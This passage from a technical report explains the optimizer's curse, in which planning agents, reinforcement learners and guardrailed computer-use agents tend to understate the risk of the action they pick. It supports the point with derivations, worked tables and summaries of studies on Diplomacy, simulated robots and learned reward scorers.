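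An agent that doesn't look ahead takes the action with the lowest estimated risk at each step. When it chooses among b equally risky actions, the estimate it picks is too low by σκ_b on average, where κ_b is again the expected maximum of b standard normal draws. Over d steps, the total is too low by dσκ_b on average. The plan with the lowest total estimate can't have a higher estimate than this agent's plan, so its estimate is too low by at least dσκ_b on average.

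For the largest possible understatement, treat each plan as one candidate. Independent errors add in variance, so a plan's total estimate has a noise of √d·σ. The lowest of K such estimates is too low by at most √(2 ln K) times this noise, even if the plans share some of their errors. With K = b^d, ln K equals d ln b, so the limit is

√d·σ × √(2d ln b) = dσ√(2 ln b).

Both limits grow in proportion to the depth d. Longer plans have noisier estimates, and the agent has more of them to choose from. Each effect contributes a factor of √d.

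With four actions per step, the figures in units of σ are:

| Steps | Plans | Lower limit | Approximate understatement | Upper limit | Noise of a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 10.3 | 14 | 16.7 | 3.2 |

The approximate values are calculated backward from the last step, where the lowest of four estimates is on average 1.03σ too low. One step earlier, each of the four commands has its own error plus the error of the continuation with the lowest estimate. These sums have a standard deviation of about 1.2σ, so picking the lowest adds another 1.26σ, for a total of 2.3σ. Repeating this gives 6.5σ for a five-step plan.

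If each step has a true risk of 4% and its estimated risk has a noise of 1 percentage point, every five-step plan has a true risk of 20%. The estimated risk averages 20% for a plan fixed in advance, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but only about 13.5% for the plan that looks safest.

Planning ahead can still make the agent safer if the commands differ in true risk. Suppose the true risks at each step have a spread of 1 point, equal to the noise. The chosen plan's estimated risk then averages 10.8%, and its true risk averages 15.4%. Half of the apparent reduction in risk is real, as it would be for a single choice with the same noise and spread.

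The understatement also grows with depth if the simulator repeats its mistakes. Suppose the same four commands are available at every step, and the simulator makes the same error about a command each time it appears. The plan that looks safest then uses the command with the lowest error at all five steps. Its total simulated risk is too low by 5.1σ, the lower limit in the table.

Many language-model agents search less widely than this. Mei and colleagues, for example, simulate only one sequence per candidate, so four candidates followed for five steps give four plans instead of 1,024. The understatement is then 1.03 × 2.24σ, or 2.3σ, and grows only with the square root of depth. To save computation, their agent also proposes several actions only when it is uncertain and drops candidates that amount to the same action. Both measures leave fewer estimates to select from.

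### Accumulated error is a different problem

Long simulations also go wrong because each step starts from the predicted result of the previous one. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments. At that accuracy, if mistakes were independent, a five-step simulation would be right at every step 95% of the time, but a 50-step simulation only 61% of the time. Predictions of web pages also get worse the further ahead they go. According to the survey, the WebDreamer study found that short descriptions of what an action changes work well for ranking actions a few steps ahead, but get worse faster than other formats as plans get longer.

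Accumulated error makes the forecast for any plan less accurate, even a plan fixed in advance. In the five-step example, it raises the noise from σ to 2.2σ, but the errors still average zero. The estimates become too low on average only when the agent compares plans and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk. Accumulated error worsens this bias because larger errors push the lowest estimate further below that plan's true risk, on average.

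To separate the simulator's ordinary bias from the bias due to selection, you could simulate a set of plans, pick one at random, run it somewhere safe and record the error in its simulated risk. Over many sets, the scatter of these errors shows how inaccurate the simulator is, and their average shows its ordinary bias. You would then do the same with the plan the agent picks from each set. If the simulator tends to omit hazards in long rollouts, the simulated risk will be too low on average for both the random plans and the agent's picks. The difference between the two average errors is the part due to selection.

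### How learning passes the error backward

An agent can also learn the value of its actions from experience instead of simulating plans each time. In Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will eventually get if it takes action a in state s. After taking the action, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and updates its estimate:

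Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The step size α determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum is taken over noisy estimates. When b actions are equally good and their errors are independent, it is too high by σκ_b on average. The update passes γ times that excess back to the previous state, where it becomes part of the next maximum. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that overestimates are more likely to spread this way than underestimates, because the agent selects the highest value.

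If the estimates in every state keep having fresh errors of size σ, the bias B grows until B = γ(B + σκ_b), which gives

B = γσκ_b / (1 − γ).

With four equally good actions and γ = 0.99, the bias reaches about 102σ. This is a severe case, since real actions differ in value and learning averages out some of the noise. If the agent stores each estimate separately in a table, visits every state often enough and reduces the step size at a suitable rate, the errors disappear in the long run. A neural network generalises from the states it has seen, so its errors can persist.

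In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified this "systematic overestimation of utility values" as a major reason combining reinforcement learning with neural networks and similar methods often failed. They derived conditions under which the bias should make learning fail, and their experiments with popular methods supported the theory.

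Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. A state one step farther away should then be worth 0.99. But if the agent chooses among four equally good actions whose estimates have a noise of 0.01, the highest estimate averages 1.0103, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 1.0002. The farther state now looks as good as the nearer one, so the agent can no longer tell from the estimates which way the goal lies.

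In 2010 Hado van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning, which separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) writes out the update, which for Q₁ is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)],

where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in the new state. At each step the agent randomly picks which set to update, and the two swap roles when it updates Q₂. The second set serves the same purpose as a fresh batch of rollouts for a chosen command.

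Experiments with this method give good evidence that selection causes the bias. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver simulated a single update in which all actions had the same true value and the estimates had independent, standard normal errors. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value. The bias disappeared when they evaluated the chosen action with a second, independent set of estimates, although that set was just as noisy.

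They also fitted estimates for ten actions to exact true values at a sample of states. The data had no random noise, but the highest of the ten estimates was still often above the true value because the fitted curves were wrong at states outside the sample. Using a second set of estimates to evaluate the chosen action brought the average error much closer to zero. A world model trained on perfectly accurate records could cause the optimizer's curse in the same way, through its errors about situations missing from those records.

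The remedy works less well if the two sets of estimates make similar mistakes. For normally distributed errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.8, the second set removes only a fifth of the bias. Double DQN, a version for neural networks, uses the current network to choose the action and a separate "target" network, usually an older copy, to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN's approach as only a partial fix.

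### Underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent two quantities to predict: the total reward Q_r and the total cost Q_c, where cost measures harm such as collisions. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost below a limit L. A common method is to maximise

Q_r − λ(Q_c − L),

where the multiplier λ is the penalty for cost. The method raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimate is below.

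When λ is positive, the agent favours actions with low estimated costs, and the lowest estimate tends to be too low, as in the choice between commands. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason agents break their safety limits. The underestimate then becomes the learning target for earlier actions and can build up, like the overestimate in Q-learning. If λ is zero, cost errors don't influence the choice, so this bias arises mainly when the limit matters.

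Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost can do more damage than errors in reward because the method compares the cost with a fixed limit, like the administrator's 3% threshold. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the estimate is 20, the method will lower the penalty when it should raise it.

Several groups have checked the estimates against real outcomes in simulated environments. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues compared the costs predicted by two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. Both methods are on-policy, meaning that they learn from data collected with the current policy. Both consistently underestimated the costs during training, across a range of tasks.

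Off-policy methods also reuse older data, so they need less new experience but have to predict the results of actions that the data may cover poorly. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, SAC-Lag, and measured its true cost over 100 episodes at each check. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often exceeded the limit. Both groups plotted the bias over training instead of giving an average size, so their results are hard to compare with the σκ_b formula.

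In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) compared safe reinforcement learning methods on five navigation tasks, running each method ten times with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Early in training, the methods underestimated the cost and exceeded the limit. They concluded that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores. Their method, COX-Q, combines predictions from several networks, and the bias in its cost estimates shrank to about zero during training.

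They also trained driving agents and tested each in 2,000 simulated runs per scenario. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, the corrected method Wu and colleagues had developed.

| Scenario | Collisions with CAL | Collisions with COX-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 |

These differences don't measure the effect of better cost estimates. COX-Q also explores differently, and the researchers trained each driving agent only once.

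The underestimates probably have another cause besides selection. An agent that has rarely experienced a collision may underestimate the risk of every action, including one picked at random. Unlike the double Q-learning simulation, these studies don't separate the two causes.

One remedy is to train two cost networks and use the higher prediction for each action. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, which they attribute to the networks making similar errors. Some bias can remain even when the errors are independent. With four actions that have the same true cost and normally distributed errors, using the higher of two predictions cuts the average underestimation from 1.03σ to 0.27σ. With ten actions, it falls from 1.54σ to about 0.7σ.

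CAL instead trains several networks and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average prediction. This penalises actions on which the networks disagree, so it can change which action the agent picks. But the agent may then avoid safe actions merely because it has little data on them.

Gao and colleagues developed a method that records states where harm occurred and raises the predicted harm for similar states. To test whether any increase would be enough, they replaced this adjustment with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Performance fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3.

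An agent that learns by acting can discover that it has underestimated a cost, but only by incurring it. An agent that learns from a fixed set of past records doesn't get that correction before deployment. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a cautious upper estimate from several cost networks in this case, which leaves the agent with fewer policies to choose from.

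## Has the effect been measured in agents that simulate before acting?

Measuring the optimizer's curse in an agent requires comparing the estimate for the action it chose with that action's actual outcome. If the gap widens as the agent considers more candidates, that suggests selection is a cause, because ordinary bias doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

Hu and Tang made this comparison for language models that rewrite their own instructions, but those models don't act in an environment. Three studies from October and November 2026 used agents that are more like the disk-cleaning agent. These agents play a board game or control a simulated robot, so the researchers could work out what each choice actually led to.

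### Choosing orders in Diplomacy

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models as world models for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and all orders take effect at once, so the result of an order depends on what everyone else has ordered. A rules engine can calculate the next board from any combination of orders, so the researchers could check every prediction exactly.

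Their agent played one country, while DipNet, a program that imitates human players, controlled the other six. In each movement phase, the agent considered several candidates, each a complete set of orders for its units. DipNet also generated these candidates, which included the orders it would have played itself and others it sampled with some randomness. The world model was a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers had trained on 320,000 moves from recorded games. It predicted the board that would follow each candidate. The agent scored each predicted board by counting the supply centres it would hold and adding 0.1 for each of its surviving units, then played the candidate with the highest score.

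Ni and colleagues ran two versions of this experiment. In the realistic version, the model received only the agent's own orders. In the other, it also received the orders the opponents were about to give, which the researchers could supply because DipNet always plays the same orders on the same board. On movement phases from recorded human games, the same model predicted the entire next board correctly 77.0% of the time with everyone's orders, but only 1.9% with one player's.

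Without the opponents' orders, the predicted gain of the chosen candidate rose as the agent considered more candidates, up to 32, but the realised gain did not. The agent finished with almost no more supply centres than with a single candidate. With the opponents' orders, it won more centres as the number of candidates grew, and at ten candidates it did nearly as well as an agent that scored its options with the rules engine.

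The realistic version is a clear case of the optimizer's curse. The weight w from the earlier formulas, which is the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real, was close to zero. The other version rules out the explanation that all the candidates were equally good, because the agent could find better ones when its predictions were accurate.

Knowing the opponents' orders raises w in two ways, which the experiment can't separate. It lowers the noise σ by making the predictions more accurate. It also widens the true spread τ, because an attack that is excellent against one set of orders and useless against another is only average until you know which set the opponents chose.

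Another test in the study suggests why the noise harmed the choice so much. The researchers changed an agent's orders and checked whether the predicted board changed when it should. When the new orders made no difference to the real outcome, models trained on 20,000 moves still predicted a different board in 51.5% of cases (with 1.7 billion parameters) and 59.6% (with 8 billion). Supplying the other players' orders lowered these figures to 33.1% and 29.4%. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models fill in the missing orders differently for different candidates. A candidate can then look best because the model happened to predict weak opposition to it, which is an error specific to that candidate.

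The study has limits as a measurement of the curse. It plots the predicted and realised gains without listing them, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with σκ_K. The candidates weren't all drawn from the same pool. DipNet's random variations are probably a little worse on average than its preferred orders, and if the world model systematically overrates unusual orders, ordinary bias would explain part of the widening gap. The opponents never adapted to the agent, whereas people would. The study measured territory gained, so the result concerns value, not the risk of harm.

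### Plans that succeeded only inside the model

The same study found a much larger gap with a different cause. An agent following DipNet's policy played ten phases inside a world model from each of 500 starting boards. The researchers then replayed the agent's orders in the real game, where the opponents responded to the real board. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. An agent that played directly in the real game succeeded 65.0% of the time.

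| World model | Opponents' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Unknown | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Unknown | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | Unknown | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | Unknown | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Known | 55.6% | 50.6% |

For the fine-tuned 8B model, success fell from 82.8% to 42.2%. This 40.6-point gap is forecast error, which you would expect to find in a plan chosen at random. It isn't the optimizer's curse, because the agent made one plan per starting board and nobody picked a plan for its score.

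The gap in success rate has two parts. The agent followed the same policy in the model and in the real game but succeeded 17.8 points more often in the model, so the model made the game too easy. The other 22.8 points are the difference between playing the real game directly and replaying orders written for a predicted game. As the real board drifts from the predicted one, the orders fit it less well. Some become illegal and have no effect, and the agent can't respond to what it sees.

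More training data seems to reduce the optimism. In a separate set of games, the model trained on 320,000 moves predicted success in 72.5% of cases, while the same policy succeeded in 62.9% when it played from the same boards in the real game. That model still overrated the orders the agent picked in the candidate experiment. If an agent generated many plans inside such a model and kept the one with the best predicted outcome, it would add selection bias to this forecast error.

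### A robot with a deliberately flawed simulator

Khattar and colleagues measured harm as well as success. Their robot arm had to move objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands, and without gripping anything in the wrong place. They ran each of 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark ten times. At each decision, a model called π0.5 used camera images and a written instruction to generate between 1 and 75 candidates, each a short sequence of movements.

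The robot's world was a simulation in the physics engine MuJoCo. A second copy of the engine simulated five control steps of each candidate and gave it separate scores for safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the candidate with the highest average of the two scores, then repeated the procedure. The researchers put errors only into the second copy, so they could calculate the true score of every action the robot took.

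The researchers tested three kinds of simulator error. One added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The simulator doesn't affect the result when there is only one candidate, because there is nothing to choose between.

| Simulator that scored the candidates | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
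|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

With the three kinds of error combined, going from 1 candidate to 75 lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. An exact simulator lowered them to 4.5%, so the flawed simulators achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Even that is uncertain, because the 1.2-point drop would have a standard error of about 1.4 points if the runs were independent. On average, searching with a flawed simulator was at best slightly safer than not searching, and there is no sign that it was more dangerous.

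The chosen actions scored too high. With noisy positions and 75 candidates, their average score was 0.190 in the flawed simulator and 0.020 in the exact one. With the two errors in the arm's response, the flawed scores were about 22% and 21% too high (0.0328 against 0.0268, and 0.0310 against 0.0256). These gaps could include ordinary bias, but for two groups of runs the study also reports how the gap changed with the number of candidates.

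In a task with a frying pan and noisy positions, the gap between the two scores grew from 0.115 with 5 candidates to 0.197 with 75, a factor of 1.7. The true score barely changed, so the selection was almost entirely luck and the formula σκ_K should apply, which predicts a factor of 2.1. In a group of obstacle tasks, the gap grew by a factor of 1.13 between 30 and 75 candidates, compared with a predicted 1.18. This agreement is only rough evidence, because the averages come from whatever situations the robot reached with each number of candidates, and Khattar and colleagues chose both examples after seeing the results.

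### Unsafe actions that looked safe

The robot could take an unsafe action for two reasons. Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation, but the action's score for progress outweighed the penalty. This would happen even with an exact simulator. At other times the simulator predicted no violation, but the action caused one. Khattar and colleagues call these "missed unsafe" choices and counted them in 40 of the 60 cases, for which they had saved the scores.

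For noisy positions, a stricter rule was tested on decisions from runs with 75 candidates, using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75 candidates at each decision. The rule discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the most predicted progress from the rest. It chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75, and none of these actions had a predicted violation.

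Part of this rise may come from which decisions the researchers counted. In 268 decisions, none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing and the researchers left those decisions out of the count for 5 candidates. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one that looked safe, so that count includes the 268, which are probably among the most dangerous. If about a quarter of them ended in a missed unsafe choice, they would account for the whole increase of 66.

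The results for the other two errors don't have this problem, because the researchers counted missed unsafe choices in separate runs for each number of candidates, using the robot's ordinary rule. As the number of candidates grew, these choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly, while the total number of decisions varied by less than 1%. Increases this large would be very unlikely by chance if the choices were independent, but they are not fully independent, because one collision can last for several decisions and be counted more than once.

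When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the share of runs with any violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 7.8% with 75, although missed unsafe choices became more common. The two measures cover different sets of cases, so one can fall while the other rises. A wider search helps the robot avoid the violations its simulator predicts, so a growing share of the remaining violations are ones the simulator doesn't predict. A person who checked only the simulator's warnings would be less likely to catch a remaining violation as the search widened.

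Both rules picked the action with the most predicted progress among the candidates that looked safe, not the one with the lowest estimated risk. The disk-cleaning agent might likewise pick the most useful of several actions that look equally safe. In these robot tasks, progress and safety can conflict, because the quickest path to an object may pass close to a hand. Selecting for progress therefore tends to favour actions near the limit of what is safe, where small errors in the simulator matter most. A robot that chose at random among the safe-looking candidates might not show the same increase.

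Some groups of tasks had much worse results. In the hardest tasks near simulated people, with an arm that responded too strongly in simulation, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. Increasing the number of runs per case to 18 gave a similar rise, from 13% to 20%. In a task with a banana and an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, but each figure comes from ten runs. Khattar and colleagues point out that they picked these groups because of their results, so these figures are evidence that a wider search can be harmful, but not of how often it is.

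### An exact simulator with a flawed score

An agent also needs a way to judge the outcomes it predicts. In the disk example, someone has to decide which files are needed. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) isolated this part of the problem by having simulated robots plan with the exact physics of their environment while a small neural network scored the outcomes. The network had learned to score from judgements, made by people or by a program, about which of two recorded movements was better.

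The tasks included running with two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For the running tasks, crowdworkers made 2,000 judgements, which agreed with the true ranking 73% and 64% of the time, respectively. For the arm, a program supplied most of the judgements, with deliberate mistakes included. The two researchers also compared some drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing which had the higher true score.

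At each step, the planner started from the movements of a policy that imitated demonstrations. It made 256 noisy variations, scored each over the next 20 steps, and carried out their weighted average. A gentle search weighted the plans fairly evenly, while a hard search put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring plans, which is close to picking the single best of 256. The table shows the true return, the task's own score summed over a run.

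| Task and source of judgements | Imitating policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

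Bakshi and Bose report losses of up to 76% of true return, which matches the fall from 898 to 216 on the drawer task with a person's judgements. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all ten of its runs, while hard search never opened it in twenty. The last column shows that the flawed score caused most of the loss. With an exact score, hard search did better than the imitating policy on every task in the table except Hopper, where the robot often fell over because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead.

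Search helped on the window task regardless of the number of judgements. With 2,000 judgements instead of 500, hard search beat the imitating policy on the drawer task, reaching 948, but it still fell to 319 on the plate task.

Another test used best-of-N selection, with N noisy copies of the imitating policy's action as the candidates. A single noisy action repeated at every step earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a scorer trained on 500 judgements, picking the highest-scored of 16 candidates earned 530 and 375. On the plate task, selection was already worse than a single noisy action at N = 4. With 2,000 judgements, selection beat the single noisy action at every N.

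On average, noise independent of the true values can't make a single choice worse than a random one, so the losses at N = 16 suggest another cause. The scorer may give worse actions higher scores in some situations, or its errors may add up over a run. Random noise in the robot's movements partly cancels from one step to the next, while a scorer with a consistent bias pushes the arm the same way each time. The robot can then end up in places where the scorer is even less accurate.

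The study partly supports this second explanation. At individual points along the imitating policy's path, hard search gained more on average than a cautious search rule in 10 of 13 settings. But its worst loss at a single point was between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of the true plan returns, and a robot that chooses again at every step has many chances to reach such a point.

Bakshi and Bose attribute only some of the failures to the optimizer's curse. They recalculated the scorer's estimate for the run the robot carried out. On the drawer task with a program's judgements, harder search raised this estimate while the true return fell. In one recorded run, the arm moved to a part of its workspace that was missing from the training data, and they classify the failure as the extremal type of Goodhart's law. On the plate task, and with a person's judgements, harder search lowered both the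 estimate and the true return. They interpret this as the optimizer's curse, in which a plan's lucky score drops when the planner re-evaluates the situation a step later. They present both explanations as interpretations of the data, not as proven mechanisms.

All of these results come from simulated robots and small scorers. Most figures are based on ten or twenty runs, and only two people supplied the drawer and plate judgements. The researchers repeated parts of the study with a learned physics model and with a scorer that saw only camera images, and harder search lowered the true return in those tests too.

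### Why an accurate scorer can still choose badly

The scorer behind the worst result agreed with 97% of the judgements held out of its training data, the highest rate of any scorer in the study. A second drawer scorer agreed with 88% of its held-out judgements, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return among the planner's own candidates. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was just 0.08 on recorded steps but 0.66 among the candidates. Test results on recorded movements therefore gave almost no indication of how well a scorer would choose.

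A random pair of recorded movements is usually easy to compare, while the candidates at one decision are nearly alike. The person found 55 of the 300 pairs too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose instead ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they ranked only the pairs the person had been able to decide. The scorer needed the close comparisons because they resemble the choices a planner has to make.

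*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for robot models that propose an action, predict the scene that will follow and estimate its value. The value estimates distinguished promising situations from hopeless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they missed information useful for ranking the candidate actions within a situation. A simple formula ranked the candidates as well from the predicted scene as from the real one. Similarly, the disk-cleaning agent's simulator could be good at recognising risky servers but poor at comparing five commands on one server.

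The same paper points out that running every candidate once in the real environment doesn't reveal the true quality of the best one. What happens after each action is partly random, so the optimizer's curse affects the best result even without simulator error. Its remedy is to restore the exact starting state and continue each candidate several times.

### Agents that use a computer

The closest real systems to the disk-cleaning agent are computer-use agents with a predictive guardrail, a safety check that predicts what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one. One example of delayed harm in the paper is an agent that cleans up logs and so makes a later audit impossible. In SafePred's system, the agent proposes candidate actions, and a language model predicts the short-term and long-term consequences of each action and lists the safety policies the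 action would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into a risk score.

SafePred keeps every candidate action with a risk score at or below a threshold and lets the agent choose among them, rather than taking the one with the lowest score. If none qualifies, the agent receives an explanation and proposes new candidates, up to a maximum number of attempts. Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. These rates measure the agent's behavior with the guardrail in place, which can be safe even if the risk scores are inaccurate.

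*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions cause safer behaviour. It compared agents with no predictions, agents that could use predictions as advice, and agents that had to revise an action if the prediction was bad. On office-style computer tasks, the compulsory check raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text. On simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three.

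The safety gains sometimes persisted when the researchers corrupted the content of the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. For the same reason, a fall in accidents after someone installs a guardrail is poor evidence that the guardrail's risk estimates are right.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions directly on recorded runs. Because most recorded actions are harmless, a model could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky cases. Predictions also got worse further into the future. The actions here were fixed in advance, so the test measures the simulator's ordinary errors, not the optimizer's curse.

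No published study seems to compare the estimated and actual risk of the action a computer-use agent chose, and no published computer-use agent seems to simply take the action with the lowest predicted risk. Not finding either is weak evidence that none exists, because the field is new and its terms vary. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models sorts existing evaluations into single-step accuracy, consistency over several steps, preservation of behaviour and usefulness to an agent, with no separate category for accuracy on the candidate action the agent ends up choosing.

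Some agents also produce no numerical risk estimate that researchers could compare with the actual outcome. The robot planner in *World Action Planner* (2026) ranks its candidates against one another without scoring them individually. It can still choose badly, but it has no risk estimate that could turn out too low.

The number of trials needed is probably another obstacle. Suppose an agent's chosen actions have an estimated risk of 2% and a true risk of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to run about 230 of them in a setting where the harm doesn't matter. For risks of 0.2% and 0.5%, they would need about 2,400. Progress on a task is easier to study because every run adds information about it, while most runs contain no harm.

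The table shows what each study measured, with value meaning success or gain and risk meaning harm.

| Study | Agent | Risk or value | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Diplomacy player | Value | Predicted and realised gain of the chosen orders |
| Khattar and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | Both | Flawed and exact scores of the chosen action, and the violations that the flawed simulator missed |
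| Bakshi and Bose | Simulated runners and robot arm | Value | True return with gentle and hard search |
| Chen and colleagues | Computer-use agent | Both | Safety and task success with different guardrails |
| Zhao and colleagues | Computer-use and household agents | Both | Results with and without predictions, and predicted against actual risk in recorded runs |
| Hu and Tang | Language models that rewrite their instructions | Value | Selection score and held-out score of the chosen instruction |

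## Is the action with the lowest simulated risk still the best one to take?

An agent can underestimate the risk of its actions and still make the best choices its information allows. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* makes this point about decisions in general. If the candidate actions are equally useful and their risk estimates are equally noisy, the agent usually can't do better than to take the one with the lowest estimate.

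### Why correcting the estimates can leave their order unchanged

Suppose two candidates come from the same pool and the simulator is equally noisy for both. The Bayesian formula then uses the same average m and the same weight w for each, so

corrected risk of candidate 1 = m + w(R̂₁ − m), and likewise for candidate 2;

corrected risk of 1 − corrected risk of 2 = w(R̂₁ − R̂₂).

Because w is positive, the candidate with the lower estimate also has the lower corrected risk. The corrected risk is the average true risk given the evidence, so no other way of using the same estimates leads to a safer choice on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this last step for any correct prior.

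Passing over the action with the lowest simulated risk because its estimate looks too good would lead, on average, to a riskier choice. Among ten candidates from the earlier pool, with a mean true risk of 20% and both the noise and the true spread at 3 points, the winner's estimate averages 13.5% and its true risk averages 16.7%. The runner-up's estimate averages a more believable 15.8%, but its true risk averages 17.9%.

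The agent can make this choice without knowing m, τ or σ, which it needs only to work out how risky the chosen action is. If m is uncertain, Smith and Winkler suggest moving the estimates towards a mixture of the prior average and the average of the candidates' own estimates. All the estimates still move towards the same point, so their order stays the same.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

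- Apart from the simulation, the agent has no reason to think one candidate safer than another. If it does, the candidates have different priors.
- The noise is the same for every candidate.
- A lower estimate means a lower true risk on average. This holds for normal errors, and also for counts of harmful rollouts if every candidate gets the same number of independent rollouts and the simulator is accurate. It fails if the simulator omits the worst hazards, as with the shared network drive.
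- The candidates differ only in risk.

The last assumption matters because the correction shrinks the differences between candidates even when it preserves their order. Suppose one command has an estimated risk of 13.5% and another 16.5%, but the second frees so much more space that the administrator would accept up to 2 extra percentage points of risk for it. The agent picks the first command because the estimates are 3 points apart, but it should pick the second because the corrected risks are only 1.5 points apart.

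### When the agent could also do nothing

Suppose the agent can leave the disk alone, with a known 15% risk that it fills up overnight and the database loses records. The agent's best command has an estimated risk of 13.5%, so the agent runs it. But the true risk of a command chosen this way averages 16.7%, so the agent should have done nothing.

The command may well be the best of the ten. But selection has pushed its 13.5% risk estimate down, so that estimate shouldn't be compared directly with the 15% figure, which selection hasn't affected. The corrected estimate is 20 + 0.5 × (13.5 − 20), or about 16.7%, which is above 15%.

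The lowest estimate varies from one decision to the next, so sometimes acting is right. The corrected risk is below 15% when the raw estimate is below 10%. Over many decisions with ten candidates each, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | How often the agent acts | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 15.0% |
| Act if the lowest estimate is below 15% | 72% | 15.8% |
| Act if the lowest estimate is below 10% | 9% | 14.9% |

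An agent that takes its estimates at face value does worse here than one that never acts, even though it always picks the best candidate it can identify. With a hundred candidates, the chosen candidate's true risk averages 14.7%, which makes acting 0.3 percentage points better than doing nothing. Based on the average estimate of 9.4%, the agent would expect a gain of 5.6 points.

A fixed risk limit has the same problem. To keep the corrected risk below a limit L, the agent should accept only raw estimates below

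m − (m − L)/w.

In the disk example, m is 7.2% and w is about 0.69, so the administrator's 3% limit becomes about 1.1% on the raw estimate. With 50 rollouts per command, only commands with no simulated harm would pass. If the prior is right, the adjusted limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

The agent may also be able to ask a person. Suppose a person's review would reduce the risk to 5%, and the delay is as bad as another 10 percentage points of risk. Asking is then as bad as a 15% risk, the same as doing nothing in the example above. An agent that underestimates the risk of its best command will ask too rarely.

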